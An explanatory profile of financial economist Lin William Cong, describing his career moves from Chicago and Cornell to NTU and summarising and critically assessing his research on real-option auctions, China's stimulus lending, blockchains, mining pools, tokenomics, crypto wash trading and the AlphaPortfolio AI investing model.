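# Lin William Cong: career, research and public views on AI in finance

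## Who is Lin William Cong, and where has he studied and worked?

Lin William Cong (丛林), who usually goes by Will Cong, is a financial economist best known for his work on cryptocurrencies and on artificial intelligence in investing. Since 2026 he has been President's Chair Professor of Finance, Computing and Data Science at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore. Before that he taught at the University of Chicago and then at Cornell University, where he held the Rudd Family chair. Much of his research is in FinTech, which means both the use of new digital technology in financial services and the study of its effects.

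Sources list two different employers for Cong, Cornell and NTU. Profiles by Georgetown University, Fudan University and the economics site VoxEU still give Cornell as his main post. His own website lists NTU first and marks his Cornell chair "on leave", but the biography on the same page describes Cornell in the past tense. His March 2026 CV dates the chair "2024–Present" but ends his directorship of Cornell's FinTech initiative in 2026. Cong's *Auctions of Real Options* (2012), a working paper (one circulated before a journal has accepted it), lists both universities in its author line.

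These records are consistent if Cong moved to Singapore in early 2026 and kept his Cornell chair while on leave, as tenured professors often do when they change universities. The profiles that mention only Cornell would then be out of date. NTU's *About GIFTS*, an undated page about the institute he now directs there, lists his Singapore posts but does not mention Cornell. It is unclear whether he will return to Cornell or give up the chair.

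### Harvard and Stanford

Cong comes from Shenyang in north-eastern China. As a teenager he won medals in Singapore's mathematics, physics and chemistry olympiads, so he had ties to the country before he moved to NTU. He studied at Harvard from 2005 to 2009, earning an A.B. (bachelor's degree) in mathematics and physics, with economics as a secondary field, and an A.M. (master's degree) in physics. He lists condensed matter, geophysics and quantum information as his areas, and the theorists Bertrand Halperin and Lisa Randall among his research advisers.

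He then switched to finance, taking a Ph.D. at Stanford's Graduate School of Business from 2009 to 2014. His dissertation was *Essays on Corporate Finance and Dynamic Investment*, and his advisers were Darrell Duffie, Steven Grenadier and Ilya Strebulaev. Grenadier's influence is the easiest to see, because he specialises in the timing of investments, the subject of Cong's thesis, and the two later published a paper together. Alongside the doctorate, Cong took an M.S. in statistics (2012–2013) under Bradley Efron and Tze Leung Lai, and completed doctoral courses in machine learning well before most finance departments took an interest in it.

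### Chicago Booth

Cong was an assistant professor at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business from 2014 to 2019. He recalled in a profile that he did not know he wanted to be a business school professor until his second year in the job (Allen, 2020, *2020 Best 40 Under 40 Professors*).

Cong taught a course called "Quantimental Investment" in four of his five years at Booth. The title combines "quantitative" and "fundamental", two styles of investing that practitioners often keep separate. Quantitative investors apply statistical models to many securities at once, while fundamental investors study the business behind each security. A former MBA student told Allen that the class managed a portfolio across several asset classes in real time and took instructions from guest lecturers, including the chief investment officer of Northwestern University's endowment. Cong also taught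 a version of the course to Chinese fund executives between 2016 and 2018.

His research in these years was mostly not about technology. Two papers give a fair idea of it.

### When to sell an option

The first grew out of his dissertation. On his Stanford student page, *Lin William Cong*, he presented an early version as his "job market paper", the paper a new Ph.D. shows to hiring departments. It is about real options. A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later, such as drilling on a leased tract or bringing a patent to market. The right to wait is valuable because the holder can watch how things go and invest only if they go well.

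An example shows how much. Suppose a project costs 100 to build and would be worth 150 if it stood today. Its value has no average growth but moves around with a volatility of 20% a year, and the owner discounts the future at 4% a year. Building now earns 50. In the standard formulas that Cong (2017), in *Timing of Auctions of Real Options*, takes as his starting point, the owner should build once the value reaches β/(β − 1) times the cost, where

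β = ½ − μ/σ² + √[(μ/σ² − ½)² + 2r/σ²]

and μ is the growth rate, σ the volatility and r the discount rate. Here β comes to 2, so the owner should hold out for a value of 200. The profit at that point would be 100. To turn it into today's money one multiplies by (150/200)², or 0.5625, which allows for the delay and for the chance that the value never gets to 200. Waiting is therefore worth 56.25 against 50 for building at once.

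Cong then asked what happens when the owner cannot build and has to auction the right to someone who can. Each bidder knows his own building cost but the seller does not, so she has to leave the winner some profit, which economists call an information rent. For her, this rent works like an addition to the project's cost, and Cong calls the total a "virtual strike price". If bidders' costs are spread evenly between 80 and 120 and the best bidder's cost is 100, Cong's formula adds 20. The seller would then want the project built when its value reaches 240, while the winner would build at 200.

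The seller can't control when the buyer builds, but she can delay building by selling the right later. If she holds the auction only when the value has reached 220, nobody can build at 200. In the model she doesn't know the best bidder's cost and has to time the sale based on averages, but she is still tempted to delay, and she sells later than would be best for buyer and seller together. This holds even when she has no private stake in the timing and the auction costs next to nothing. A seller who wants the project built early gains nothing by selling early, because the buyer can still wait.

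Often, though, sellers do not control the date. In takeovers, the buyer commonly makes the first approach. Cong found that bidders who can start the auction always do, once their own option is worth exercising, so investment follows sooner. In the 2017 draft, he judged such auctions too early by the standard of an ideal planner. The abstract of the published version, *Timing of Auctions of Real Options* (*Management Science*, 2020), instead compares letting bidders start with forbidding it, and reports higher welfare when they are allowed to. Both can be true, since a sale somewhat too early may still do less harm than one much too late.

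Cong tested his model on oil and gas leases in the Gulf of Mexico. Until May 1983, companies could nominate most of the tracts they wanted the US government to auction. A reform then ended nominations and put thousands of tracts into each sale. Using 5,399 leases from 1978 to 1989, he estimated that exploratory drilling was 10% to 40% more likely under the old system, in which bidders initiated the sales. His model predicts a difference in that direction.

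He calls the result suggestive and does not claim causation, which seems right. The reform put many more tracts on the market, many of them presumably poorer tracts that nobody had thought worth nominating, and some leases became longer and some royalty rates lower at the same time. Cong controls for lease length, royalties, water depth, prices, drilling costs and the size of each sale. Even so, comparing the years before and after one reform cannot fully separate the effect of who starts an auction from the effects of everything else that changed, so the paper's evidence is weaker than its theory.

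### Who got the money in China's stimulus

The second paper is empirical from the start and bears more directly on policy. At the end of 2008, the Chinese government responded to the global financial crisis with 4 trillion renminbi of extra spending over two years, equal to 12.6% of its GDP, and with looser rules and lower interest rates for bank lending. New bank loans doubled from their 2008 level. In *Credit Allocation Under Economic Stimulus*, Cong, Gao and colleagues (2019) studied which firms received the credit. They took confidential records of individual loans from the nineteen largest Chinese banks, which made about 80% of bank loans to firms, and matched them with a government survey of manufacturers.

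It is hard in such work to separate the supply of credit from the demand for it. If a firm borrows more, its bank may have become more willing to lend, or the firm may have found better uses for the money. To separate the two, the team measured how much each firm's existing banks had increased their lending to other firms in other cities and industries. A firm whose bank expanded its lending a lot could borrow more easily for reasons that had little to do with the firm's own prospects. The method depends on firms staying with their banks, and in China 95% of new loans came from a bank that the borrower already used.

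The extra credit partly achieved what the government wanted, since firms that received more of it invested more and hired more workers. Up to 2008, increases in bank lending had favoured firms that earned more from each unit of capital, as part of a long shift of resources towards private companies that had helped China to grow. In 2009 and 2010 this pattern reversed. An increase in credit supply raised borrowing by 38% more at state-owned firms than at private ones, although state-owned firms were on average less productive. The team attributes about 70% of the added misallocation to this shift from private to state firms, and the other 30% to lending to weaker private firms. The tilt towards state firms did not end as soon as the stimulus did.

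The cause is less certain. Banks with more state ownership did not expand their lending more, which counts against state ownership of the banks as the explanation. Cong and colleagues favour implicit guarantees. In a recession, they argue, lenders care more about whether a borrower will survive, and they expect the government to rescue firms with state connections. They could not test this directly, but they found that loans to state-owned and low-productivity firms went bad more often before the stimulus and that this gap closed during it, as one would expect if the state was supporting these firms. A lending boom can also hide bad loans for a time, because troubled borrowers repay old debts with new ones, so the closing gap is not conclusive evidence of guarantees.

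Later research supports the finding but explains it differently. In *Monetary Stimulus Amidst the Infrastructure Investment Spree*, which shares one author with the earlier paper, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) also found that the stimulus favoured state-owned firms and crowded out private investment. They emphasised infrastructure spending, which strengthened the effect of easy money on loans to state firms and weakened it for private ones. Cong's team had anticipated a similar explanation. Their data covered only manufacturing, and their results held when they excluded firms that traded heavily with the construction and utility sectors. The shift in credit therefore looks well supported, but the dispute is over how much of it came from lenders' hope of a bailout and how much from the building programme.

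### Cornell

The China paper and Cong's first journal article on blockchains both appeared in the 2019 volume of the *Review of Financial Studies*. From then on, most of his work was about technology. He moved to Cornell that year as associate professor of finance and Rudd Family Professor of Management. The Rudd Family post is an endowed chair, a named professorship funded by a donor's gift. Universities mostly give such chairs to senior people, but Cong was in his early thirties and did not yet have tenure, the permanent appointment that a university can end only for serious cause. He received tenure in 2021 and became a full professor in 2024.

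From 2020 to 2026 he also directed FinTech@Cornell, the university's FinTech initiative. He taught courses related to his research, which were an MBA elective called "Demystifying Big Data and FinTech", an introduction to FinTech for executives, and in 2023 a course on machine learning for investment.

Cong's CV lists several pages of prizes, many for conference papers. The Kauffman Foundation, which supports research on entrepreneurship, gave him a junior faculty fellowship in 2018, and the business-education outlet Poets&Quants put him on its "40 under 40" list of professors in 2020. In 2023 he received the best paper award in finance from *Management Science*.

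### The move to Singapore

Cong is associate dean and professor of finance at NTU's Nanyang Business School and a professor in its College of Computing and Data Science, with a courtesy appointment in economics. He is also founding director of the Global Institute of Finance, Technology, and Society (GIFTS), which NTU opened in May 2026 (NTU, *New interdisciplinary research institute for finance, tech and society launched*).

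Cong explains the move in Nanyang Business School's *Meet Prof Will Cong* (2026). He mentions the people first, then the joint appointment, and finally his belief that Asia is at a "historic inflection point" in AI and financial technology. "I would regret not contributing to this effort," he says. He would be unlikely to voice doubts in an employer's welcome interview, but the joint appointment does suit someone with degrees in physics, statistics and finance, whose coauthors now include computer scientists.

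Cong has been a special-term professor at Tsinghua University's PBC School of Finance since 2022, and has similar part-time posts at Fudan and Peking universities. Since 2025 he has also had a role in a centre on AI for social science at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute. His website lists him as the centre's founding director, while his CV lists him as its senior advisory director.

### Journals, networks and forums

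Academic editors have a good deal of influence over a field, because they decide what its leading journals print. Since 2022 Cong has been a department editor for finance at *Management Science*, which means that he decides on papers submitted in that field. He had been an associate editor there since 2020, a more junior role that consists mainly of advising on such decisions. He is a frequent author in the journal too, with ten research articles in it on his CV, counting one that is still forthcoming. He is currently an associate editor at four other journals:

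- the *Journal of Financial Intermediation* (since 2022)
- the *Review of Finance* (since 2024)
- *Operations Research* (since 2024)
- the *Journal of Investment Management* (since 2024)

From 2020 to 2023 he did the same job for the *Journal of Corporate Finance* and the *Journal of Banking and Finance*.

Cong also belongs to several research networks, which circulate economists' working papers and hold meetings. He has been a research associate of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the main American network, since 2022, and a research fellow of its European counterpart, the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR), since 2025. He became a fellow of the Asian Bureau of Finance and Economic Research (ABFER) in 2022 and a senior fellow in 2024, and he runs its programme on technology, digital markets and AI. Since 2023 he has also been a faculty member of the Initiative for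 CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), which is closer to computer science.

He also co-founded two networks, the Crypto and Blockchain Economics Research (CBER) Forum in 2020 and the AI and Big Data in Finance Research (ABFR) Forum in 2021. When they began, neither subject was a regular part of the large finance conferences.

### Work outside the university

Cong has advised companies and governments since his first years at Chicago. Cong lists these engagements in his CV, where "since" means that the work was still going on in March 2026:

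| Years | Organisation | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2025 | HoloBit | Chief scientist |
| Since 2024 | UNICEF | Expert panel on emerging technologies and children |
| Since 2023 | US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), with the firm IntegraFEC | Testifying expert |
| Since 2021 | Chainlink Labs | Senior economic adviser and senior economist |
| 2024–2025 | US Department of the Treasury, with FI Consulting | Ad hoc senior economic adviser |
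| 2022–2025 | Bank of Canada | Special adviser on digital currencies, machine learning and AI |
| 2022–2025 | Ava Labs | Academic adviser on the classification of tokens |
| 2022–2025 | SingChin Academy | Member of its education council |
| 2022–2024 | New York State Department of Financial Services | Advisory board on financial innovation |
| 2021–2024 | BlackRock | Research adviser on AI investment strategies |
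| 2021–2022 | Modular Asset Management | Adviser |
| 2015–2021 | Wall Street Blockchain Alliance | Founding advisory board |
| 2015–2020 | Ansatz Capital | Consultant on quantitative investment |
| 2015–2018 | Amino Capital | Adviser |
| 2015–2017 | String Labs | Adviser |

On his website, Cong also lists Citi, the data company DataYes and, on an ad hoc basis, the venture capital firm a16z. He says FBI agents and the New York attorney general's office have consulted him too.

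Cong has worked for both crypto companies and a regulator. Ava Labs and Chainlink Labs build blockchain technology, while the SEC has taken many crypto companies to court. His work for both sides suggests that each finds his expertise useful, and it probably gives him a better view of the industry than most academics have. It also gives him interests in what he studies. Chainlink's main product is a network of "oracles", services that feed outside data to blockchains. Since becoming an adviser to Chainlink, Cong has co-written a published primer on the economics of oracles and a working paper on oracle networks. His years at BlackRock also overlap with his research on AI in investing. These ties don't make the findings wrong, but readers of those papers should know about them.

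## What has he found about blockchains and cryptocurrency markets?

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers keep and agree on without a central owner. Bitcoin, the best-known example, relies on miners, computers that compete to add each new batch of transactions, or block, in return for new bitcoins and fees. Some blockchains also run smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically, for example by releasing a payment when goods arrive. Many platforms built on blockchains have their own tokens, digital units that people can hold, trade or spend on the platform. Cong studies how markets behave when this technology takes over work that banks, courts or exchanges used to do.

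### Smart contracts, new firms and cartels

In Impactful Research's *丛林教授谈RFS(2019)创作心得 Lin William Cong on RFS (2019)* (2024), Cong recalled that he came across blockchains and cryptocurrencies as a doctoral student at Stanford, while looking over projects for friends in venture capital. He was already thinking about them when the *Review of Financial Studies* invited papers for a special issue on FinTech. He and Zhiguo He, a colleague at Chicago, then wrote *Blockchain Disruption and Smart Contracts* (2019), which had more than 1,200 citations on Google Scholar by April 2024.

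Their argument starts with a new firm that nobody knows. Suppose buyers value a product at 100 and three in ten newcomers are frauds who will never deliver. A buyer will then pay a newcomer at most 70. If an honest newcomer has costs of 80, it stays out, and the established firms face no new competition. With a smart contract that pays only on delivery, frauds would earn nothing and so have no reason to enter, while the honest firm can enter and charge less than its rivals. Consumers gain from the extra competition.

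The same technology can also help firms to fix prices. Members of a cartel have an incentive to secretly undercut the agreed price, and a member who sells nothing in a given month can't tell whether a partner has cheated or customers have stayed away. Cartels often respond by starting a price war whenever sales collapse, so they can break down by chance even when every member is honest. But the computers that keep a blockchain have to receive information about activity on it to agree on a common record. If the sellers run those computers, they can see whether trade has dried up or gone to a partner, so cheating is harder to hide and the cartel lasts longer. Cong and He (2018) suggested preventing this by separating the record-keepers from the firms that use the record.

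The theory shows that both effects are possible, but not which is larger. Cong and He seem to have grown more careful about this kind of claim. The abstract of their 2017 draft said they would analyse how decentralisation "improves" the agreement that the computers reach. The 2018 version used "affects", and the published one used "relates to". The argument for easier entry also assumes that the contract can register whether the goods have arrived. A blockchain can't detect this itself, so somebody has to supply the information from outside.

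### Why miners share their luck

Bitcoin mining works like a lottery. Miners try numbers until someone finds one that fits the next block, and each miner's chance of winning equals her share of the network's computing power. The software adjusts the difficulty so that someone wins about every ten minutes.

A miner with 0.01% of the computing power wins a block about once every 69 days. In early 2018 a block was worth roughly $100,000, so she would have made $1,440 a day on average. But in any 30 days she had a 65% chance of making nothing, and she still had to pay for electricity. If she joins a pool that has 10% of the power and divides each reward in proportion to what its members contribute, the pool wins 14.4 blocks a day on average and she receives a thousandth of each, or $100. Her expected income is the same before fees, but its variance is a thousand times smaller, because winning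 a thousand times as often multiplies the variance by a thousand, while making each prize a thousandth of the size divides it by a million. Over 30 days she can expect about $43,200, with a standard deviation of about $2,100.

In *Decentralized Mining in Centralized Pools* (2019), Cong, He and Jiasun Li of George Mason University calculated how much miners gain from the steadier income of a pool. For a cautious miner with one machine, mining alone was worth as much as a guaranteed $4.00 a day, while joining a large pool was worth as much as a guaranteed $9.26. This difference helps explain why pools grew from 5% of Bitcoin's computing power in June 2011 to almost all of it by late 2015.

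Many people in the industry worried that a single mining pool would come to dominate. A bigger pool is less risky for miners, so it should attract more of them and grow further. A pool with more than half of the mining power could block other people's transactions, and one called GHash.io briefly passed that mark in July 2014.

Cong and his coauthors think people with this worry overlook that a miner can join several pools at once. If the miner in the example spreads her power evenly over ten pools with 1% each, her income has the same variance as in one pool with 10%. Similarly, shareholders don't need conglomerates to spread their risks, because they can buy shares in many companies themselves.

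In practice, some miners stay in their pool out of habit or loyalty, which gives pools some market power. The model predicts that large pools will then charge higher fees and therefore grow more slowly. Every new machine makes mining harder for everyone, and a large pool loses more from this than a small one, so it has less reason to attract new machines with a low fee.

The data from 2012 to 2018 support the model's prediction that larger pools charge higher fees. A pool 2.7 times as large as another charged about 0.16 percentage points more, at a time when fees were mostly 1% to 3%. The evidence on growth is weaker. Large pools grew more slowly over the whole period, but the difference was not statistically significant in 2017 and 2018. The difference may also be partly due to how the team measured a pool's size. They counted the blocks it won each month, so a pool that had a lucky month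 looked large and then seemed to shrink.

No single pool has stayed dominant for long in their data, as the model predicts. But this is a limited kind of decentralisation, because the five largest pools' combined share of computing power rose from 35% in 2012 to 69% in 2018. *Bitcoin Mining Pool Centralization*, a page by the industry vendor Spark, gives the top four pools roughly 73% of blocks and the top six over 95%. The model treats colluding pools as one big pool, and with so few pools, only a few people would need to collude.

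### Pools and electricity

The paper's other main result is that pools increase energy use. Pools make mining less risky, so miners buy more machines. The software then raises the difficulty to keep the number of blocks the same, so miners as a group spend more to win the same rewards. Each miner is better off in a pool, given what the others do, but together they would be better off without pools.

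In the simplest version of the model, pooling multiplies the network's computing power by

e^(ρR(1 − 1/N))

where ρ measures the miners' aversion to risk, R is the reward for a block and N is the number of miners. With a reward of $100,000, ten miners and the risk aversion that Cong and colleagues use as their main case, this comes to about six. They themselves speak of about five times as much computing power as with solo mining, and of more when bitcoins are worth more. Halve the risk aversion, though, and the formula gives only 2.5.

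The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. The rise of pools coincided with a huge increase in computing power, but so did rising prices and better chips, and the paper has no test that separates the effects of the three. The team also leaves out the security benefits of extra computing power. They argue that these benefits would be unlikely to justify Bitcoin's energy use, which one 2018 estimate put at more than 60 terawatt-hours a year, roughly what Switzerland consumes.

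### What makes a token valuable

In *Tokenomics: Dynamic Adoption and Valuation* (2021), Cong, Ye Li and Neng Wang tried to explain where tokens get their value. A share has value because the company may pay dividends, but most tokens pay nothing. Tokenomics is the economics of how tokens are priced, issued and used.

In their model people hold tokens because they need them for transactions on a platform. A user's benefit per unit of time is

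x^(1−α) · (N^γ · A · e^u)^α

where x is the value of the tokens she holds, N is the number of users, A is the quality of the platform and u is her own need for it. The exponents α and γ lie between 0 and 1. The important part is N. The more people use the platform, the more each of them gets out of it, as with a telephone network. If both exponents are ½, then sixteen times as many users make a given holding twice as useful.

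Users also pay a fixed cost to take part and give up the interest their money could have earned elsewhere, though an expected rise in the token's price offsets some of that loss. If the interest rate is 5% and people expect the token to gain 2.5% a year, holding it costs them only 2.5%. With α at ½, halving the cost of holding tokens makes a user want to hold four times as much. It also doubles her gain from joining, before subtracting the fixed cost, so some people join who otherwise would not have. Because the supply of tokens is fixed, a growing user base pushes up their price, and the expectation of further growth brings in users earlier. A platform where people pay in ordinary money lacks this second effect and grows more slowly.

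Tokens also make the number of users steadier. When bad news hits the platform, some people leave. But a smaller platform has more room to grow, so the token's expected gain rises, which gives others a reason to stay. Good news works the other way round. The token's price may still be volatile.

How far this applies to real tokens depends on why people hold them and for how long. In the model, nobody holds a token purely as an investment, because its expected gain is always below the interest rate, but many real buyers are speculators with little interest in the platform. If users buy tokens seconds before spending them, they gain almost nothing from the platform's growth, so the effect on adoption would be weak.

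In *Token-Based Platform Finance* (2022), Cong, Li and Wang modeled a platform that can change its token supply. They found that it should issue tokens to reward its owners when few are in circulation relative to its productivity, and buy back and destroy some when there are many. Conflicts of interest between owners and users lead to too little investment in the platform, but blockchain technology can reduce this problem.

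### Fake trades on crypto exchanges

Testing such theories requires knowing how much people really trade, which nobody knew in 2019. Wash trading means trading with oneself to make a market look busier. Crypto exchanges had a strong motive for it because CoinMarketCap, a website that sent many of them their customers, ranked exchanges almost entirely by reported volume.

In *Crypto Wash Trading* (2023), Cong, Xi Li, Ke Tang and Yang Yang looked for signs of wash trading in 448 million trades of Bitcoin, Ether, Litecoin and XRP on 29 exchanges between July and November 2019. They counted Bitstamp, Coinbase and Gemini as regulated because these exchanges had licences from New York State, and divided the other 26 by web traffic into ten larger and sixteen smaller ones. They then applied three tests to the sizes of trades.

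The first test uses Benford's law. In many sets of numbers that grow or shrink by percentages, the first digit is d with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/d), so it is 1 about 30% of the time and 9 less than 5% of the time. On Coinbase, 32.75% of Bitcoin trade sizes began with a 1, which was close enough to the predicted share to pass the test.

The second test relies on people's preference for round numbers. Among Bitstamp trades between 0.015 and 0.025 bitcoins, 16.4% were for exactly 0.02, while the most common unrounded size accounted for 2.5%. A program that fakes trades of random sizes doesn't produce these peaks.

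For the third, the team checked whether the largest 10% of trades on each exchange followed a pattern seen in stock markets, where the share of trades above a size x falls roughly in line with x^(−α), with α between 1 and 2. If α is 1.5, trades above $1 million are about 2.8 times as common as trades above $2 million.

| Sign of trouble | Regulated (3) | Larger unregulated (10) | Smaller unregulated (16) |
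|---|---|---|---|
| First digits break Benford's law in at least one currency | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| No preference for round sizes in any currency (multiples of 100 base units) | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Large trades outside the normal range in at least one currency | 0 | 5 | 13 |

Cong and colleagues also used round numbers to estimate how much volume was fake. On the regulated exchanges, about 30% of trades had round sizes. If another exchange reports 1,000 bitcoins of volume and only 50 come from trades with round sizes, the regulated exchanges' ratio would predict about 117 more from unrounded trades. The remaining 833 bitcoins, or 83% of the volume, are probably fake. The actual calculation applies the same idea using a regression on weekly data.

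By this method, fake trades made up an average of 70.9% of volume on unregulated exchanges, or 77.5% when exchanges were weighted by volume. Adjusting for differences in age, rank and web traffic lowered these figures to 61% and 71%. Before that adjustment, the figures were 82% for smaller exchanges and 53% for larger ones. Cong and colleagues also estimated that wash trades came to more than $6 trillion in the first quarter of 2020. That estimate is much rougher because it applies 2019 rates to later trading and to derivatives that the tests did not cover.

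### How far to trust the 70%

The method relies on a comparison with three regulated exchanges, including Coinbase. If honest traders on unregulated exchanges use more automated programs than those on regulated ones, it counts some of their trades as fake. Cong, Li and colleagues argue that trading programs work in much the same way everywhere. They also used two regulated exchanges at a time to judge the third, and found less than 5% wash trading. That result supports the method, but it can't show that customers on other exchanges behave the same way. The regulated exchanges were also not all beyond suspicion, since they mentioned in their 2021 draft that Coinbase had paid a fine over wash trading from several years earlier.

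The estimates for individual exchanges are less reliable than the average. The adjustments raise the estimate for Bitfinex from 2% to 31% and lower the one for Bittrex from 52% to 19%. The published margins of error are only a few percentage points because they account for chance variation in the sample but not for the choice of model. The tests also sometimes contradict one another. Lbank passed both the first-digit test and the large-trade test, yet an estimated 98% of its volume was fake. Bitfinex failed the first-digit test for two currencies but has one of the lowest estimates.

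Even the lowest of the averages implies that most of the volume on these exchanges was fake, and honest traders would have to behave very unusually to explain why the smaller exchanges failed the tests. But the tests cannot identify particular fake trades or who made them. Some exchanges rewarded customers for trading, as Fcoin did with tokens, and those customers may have traded with themselves without any help from the exchange.

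The effect of regulation is also uncertain. Licensed exchanges may have behaved well because New York inspected them, or honest exchanges may have been more willing to apply for a licence. Cong and colleagues say they can't establish the cause. Binance, Huobi and OKEx had some form of registration or licensed subsidiary in Britain or Japan, and each failed only one or two tests, but on average an estimated more than half of their volume was still wash trading.

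Exchanges had denied similar accusations before. Several disputed the fund manager Bitwise's 2019 claim to the SEC that much of the reported volume was false, and OKEx called another set of allegations that year "inaccurate and misleading". But Coinsquare, a Canadian exchange outside the sample, admitted in 2020 to about 840,000 wash trades worth some 590,000 bitcoins.

Later research mostly supports the team's finding that wash trading exists, but supports its estimate of the amount less clearly. Arash Aloosh and Jiasun Li found direct proof, which statistical tests can't provide, in leaked account records from the defunct exchange Mt. Gox that showed traders filling their own orders. But the large-trade test did not detect the wash trading there. Dan Amiram, Evgeny Lyandres and Daniel Rabetti extended the method to newer data and calculated lower bounds. The 70% figure describes late 2019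 and may be out of date. CoinMarketCap and others have since changed how they rank exchanges, and anyone who wants to fake trades can now read the paper and design a program that passes all three tests.

### Who paid for the research

Cong began advising Chainlink Labs and Ava Labs after he had circulated drafts of all these papers, so that work can't explain their results. The mining paper's listed funders include the Kauffman Foundation and university centres, but no crypto company.

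*Crypto Wash Trading* had no support from any exchange, as the team states, but its journal version lists a Ripple research programme among its funders. Ripple is not an exchange, but it is closely tied to XRP, one of the four currencies in the study. The 2021 draft does not list Ripple and already has the same main estimate, so the funding is unlikely to have influenced it. Cong's work as an expert for the SEC raises the opposite concern, because the paper makes a case for regulation, but the finding came more than three years before that work.

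Cong has also studied oracles, the data services that Chainlink sells. They fill the gap in the theory of smart contracts because they can report whether the goods have arrived. Cong was already advising Chainlink when he, Eswar Prasad and Daniel Rabetti posted the working paper *Financial and Informational Integration through Decentralized Oracle Networks* (2024). A finding that oracles help blockchains would also be good for Chainlink's business, so it needs confirmation from researchers without a stake in the company more than his earlier results do.

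## What has he found about AI in investing and about data in the economy?

Quantitative investors usually forecast each stock's return and then use the forecasts to decide how much of each stock to hold. In *AlphaPortfolio*, Cong, Tang and Wang (2026) merged these two steps by having a neural network choose the portfolio directly and training it on the portfolio's results.

The paper first circulated in 2019. Cong's March 2026 CV lists it as under revision at the *Journal of Financial Economics*. *Generative AI and Knowledge-Informed Deep Learning for Asset Pricing and Investment Management*, his slides from June 2026 (Cong, 2026), cites it as a 2026 article in that journal, so the journal has presumably accepted it. In the slides, he calls the paper's model the first "large" model in finance, though it has only a few million parameters, far fewer than today's language models have.

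### How AlphaPortfolio works

The goal is a high Sharpe ratio, which is an investment's average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of that excess return. Suppose a fund earns 10% a year on average, Treasury bills pay 2%, and the difference has a volatility of 16%. The fund's Sharpe ratio is 8/16, or 0.5. A fund with the same average return but a volatility of 4% has a ratio of 2. If returns follow a bell curve, the first fund does worse than Treasury bills in about 31 years out of 100, and the second in about two.

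Each month the model takes in the past 12 months of data on 51 characteristics of every stock, such as its recent returns, the company's profitability and the change in its inventories. A transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, turns this history into a list of numbers that represents the stock.

Another network then compares the stocks with one another. For stocks i and j it calculates

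βᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

where qᵢ and kⱼ are lists of numbers derived from the two stocks' histories and d is a scaling constant. The larger βᵢⱼ is, the more the information about stock j counts in the assessment of stock i. An airline's score can therefore depend on what has been happening to oil companies. Each stock ends up with a "winner score" between −1 and 1.

The portfolio buys the 10% of stocks with the highest scores and sells short the 10% with the lowest, meaning it borrows and sells them to profit if their prices fall. It weights each stock it buys in proportion to e raised to the power of the stock's score. If it bought only three stocks, with scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, it would put 47%, 32% and 21% of the money into them.

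At first the scores are random and the portfolios are poor. In training, the computer picks a past month, calculates the Sharpe ratio of the model's portfolios over the next 12 months, and adjusts the model's parameters in the direction that would have raised it. It goes through all the training months 30 times. This is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding the results of its actions rather than by showing it correct answers. It suits this problem because nobody has a list of correct portfolios to copy. Reinforcement learning is also good at handling actions that change their surroundings, but the main version makes little use of this because the model's trades don't move prices.

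### Is one step better than two?

A forecasting model is trained to predict returns accurately for every stock, including those that no investor would hold. In the second step, the optimiser can magnify the forecast errors because it gives the most weight to the stocks with the highest predicted returns, and some of those predictions are high only because they are wrong.

In *AlphaPortfolio*, an earlier, more detailed draft, Cong, Tang and colleagues (2021) measured how much the single step adds. For comparison, they used the same kind of transformer to forecast returns, then ranked stocks by the forecasts and held them in equal amounts.

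| Method | Sharpe ratio, all stocks | Sharpe ratio, without the smallest companies |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast returns, then rank stocks | 0.94 | 1.85 |
| Choose the portfolio directly | 1.55 | 2.03 |
| Choose directly and compare stocks | 2.00 | 2.21 |

The last column leaves out companies below the 20th percentile of size on the New York Stock Exchange. Among the rest, the two-step method does nearly as well as the direct one, so most of the performance there seems to come from the transformer and the data. The gap looks much larger in the team's preferred comparison, which weights the two-step portfolio by company size and so lowers its Sharpe ratio to 0.36. But weighting AlphaPortfolio's own picks by size also lowers their Sharpe ratio to below 1.5 and their risk-adjusted return to below 5% a year.

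In *Machine Learning Meets Markowitz* (2026), Wang, Gao and colleagues also found that an end-to-end method beats the two-stage approach. One of them, Campbell Harvey, has written with Cong on other subjects.

The direct method also lets the investor choose a different goal. Cong and his coauthors trained one version to maximise a fund manager's pay, which was a 0.5% fee plus a tenth of the gains. It earned 43% a year with a volatility of 24%, and seemed to favour small and illiquid stocks. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.79, lower than the original's, as one would expect when the manager shares in gains but not losses.

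### Results on past data

The team trained the model on US stocks from July 1965 to the end of 1989 and tested it on the years from 1990 to June 2016, updating it once a year. The test was "out-of-sample", meaning the model made each choice without having seen the returns that followed. The portfolio earned 17.0% a year with a volatility of 8.5%, which gives the Sharpe ratio of 2.00. Its alpha, the return that standard measures of risk don't explain, was 13.7% to 17.4% a year, depending on the measure. Without the smallest tenth of companies, $1,000 invested in 1990 would have grown to $91,140 before trading costs.

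Results this good on past data always invite the question of whether anyone could have earned them.

#### Trading costs

The portfolio holds a stock for four months on average, which is long for a machine-learning strategy. Cong and colleagues report that a 0.1% charge on every trade leaves the Sharpe ratio at 2.01, no lower than without it. This seems inconsistent with their turnover figures. By their measure, the portfolio trades about $1.04 of stock a month for each dollar of capital, so the charge should reduce the yearly return by about 1.2 percentage points and the ratio to about 1.86.

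The results for a 1% charge are odder. After retraining the model to account for the charge, they report a return of 16.6% and a Sharpe ratio of 1.68. At the turnover they give for this version, costs would be about 7.7% a year, so the portfolio would have had to earn about 24% before costs, well above the 17% it earned when trading was free. The reported returns may not deduct the costs in full.

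A version that never sells short, and so never has to borrow shares, had a Sharpe ratio of 1.16 across all stocks and 1.60 without the smallest companies. These are still good results, though this version moves much more with the market.

#### Stocks that are hard to trade

The economists Avramov, Cheng and Metzker have argued that machine-learning strategies make much of their profit from stocks that are hard to trade, such as those of tiny companies or companies without a credit rating. As the table above shows, AlphaPortfolio does better without the smallest companies. For the period 1991 to 2014, leaving them out raised its Sharpe ratio from 1.90 to 2.08 but lowered that of an earlier method by Freyberger, Neuhierl and Weber from 2.75 to 1.04. Cong and his coauthors explain that small stocks may offer high returns but also make a portfolio more volatile, so a model rewarded for its Sharpe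 ratio avoids them.

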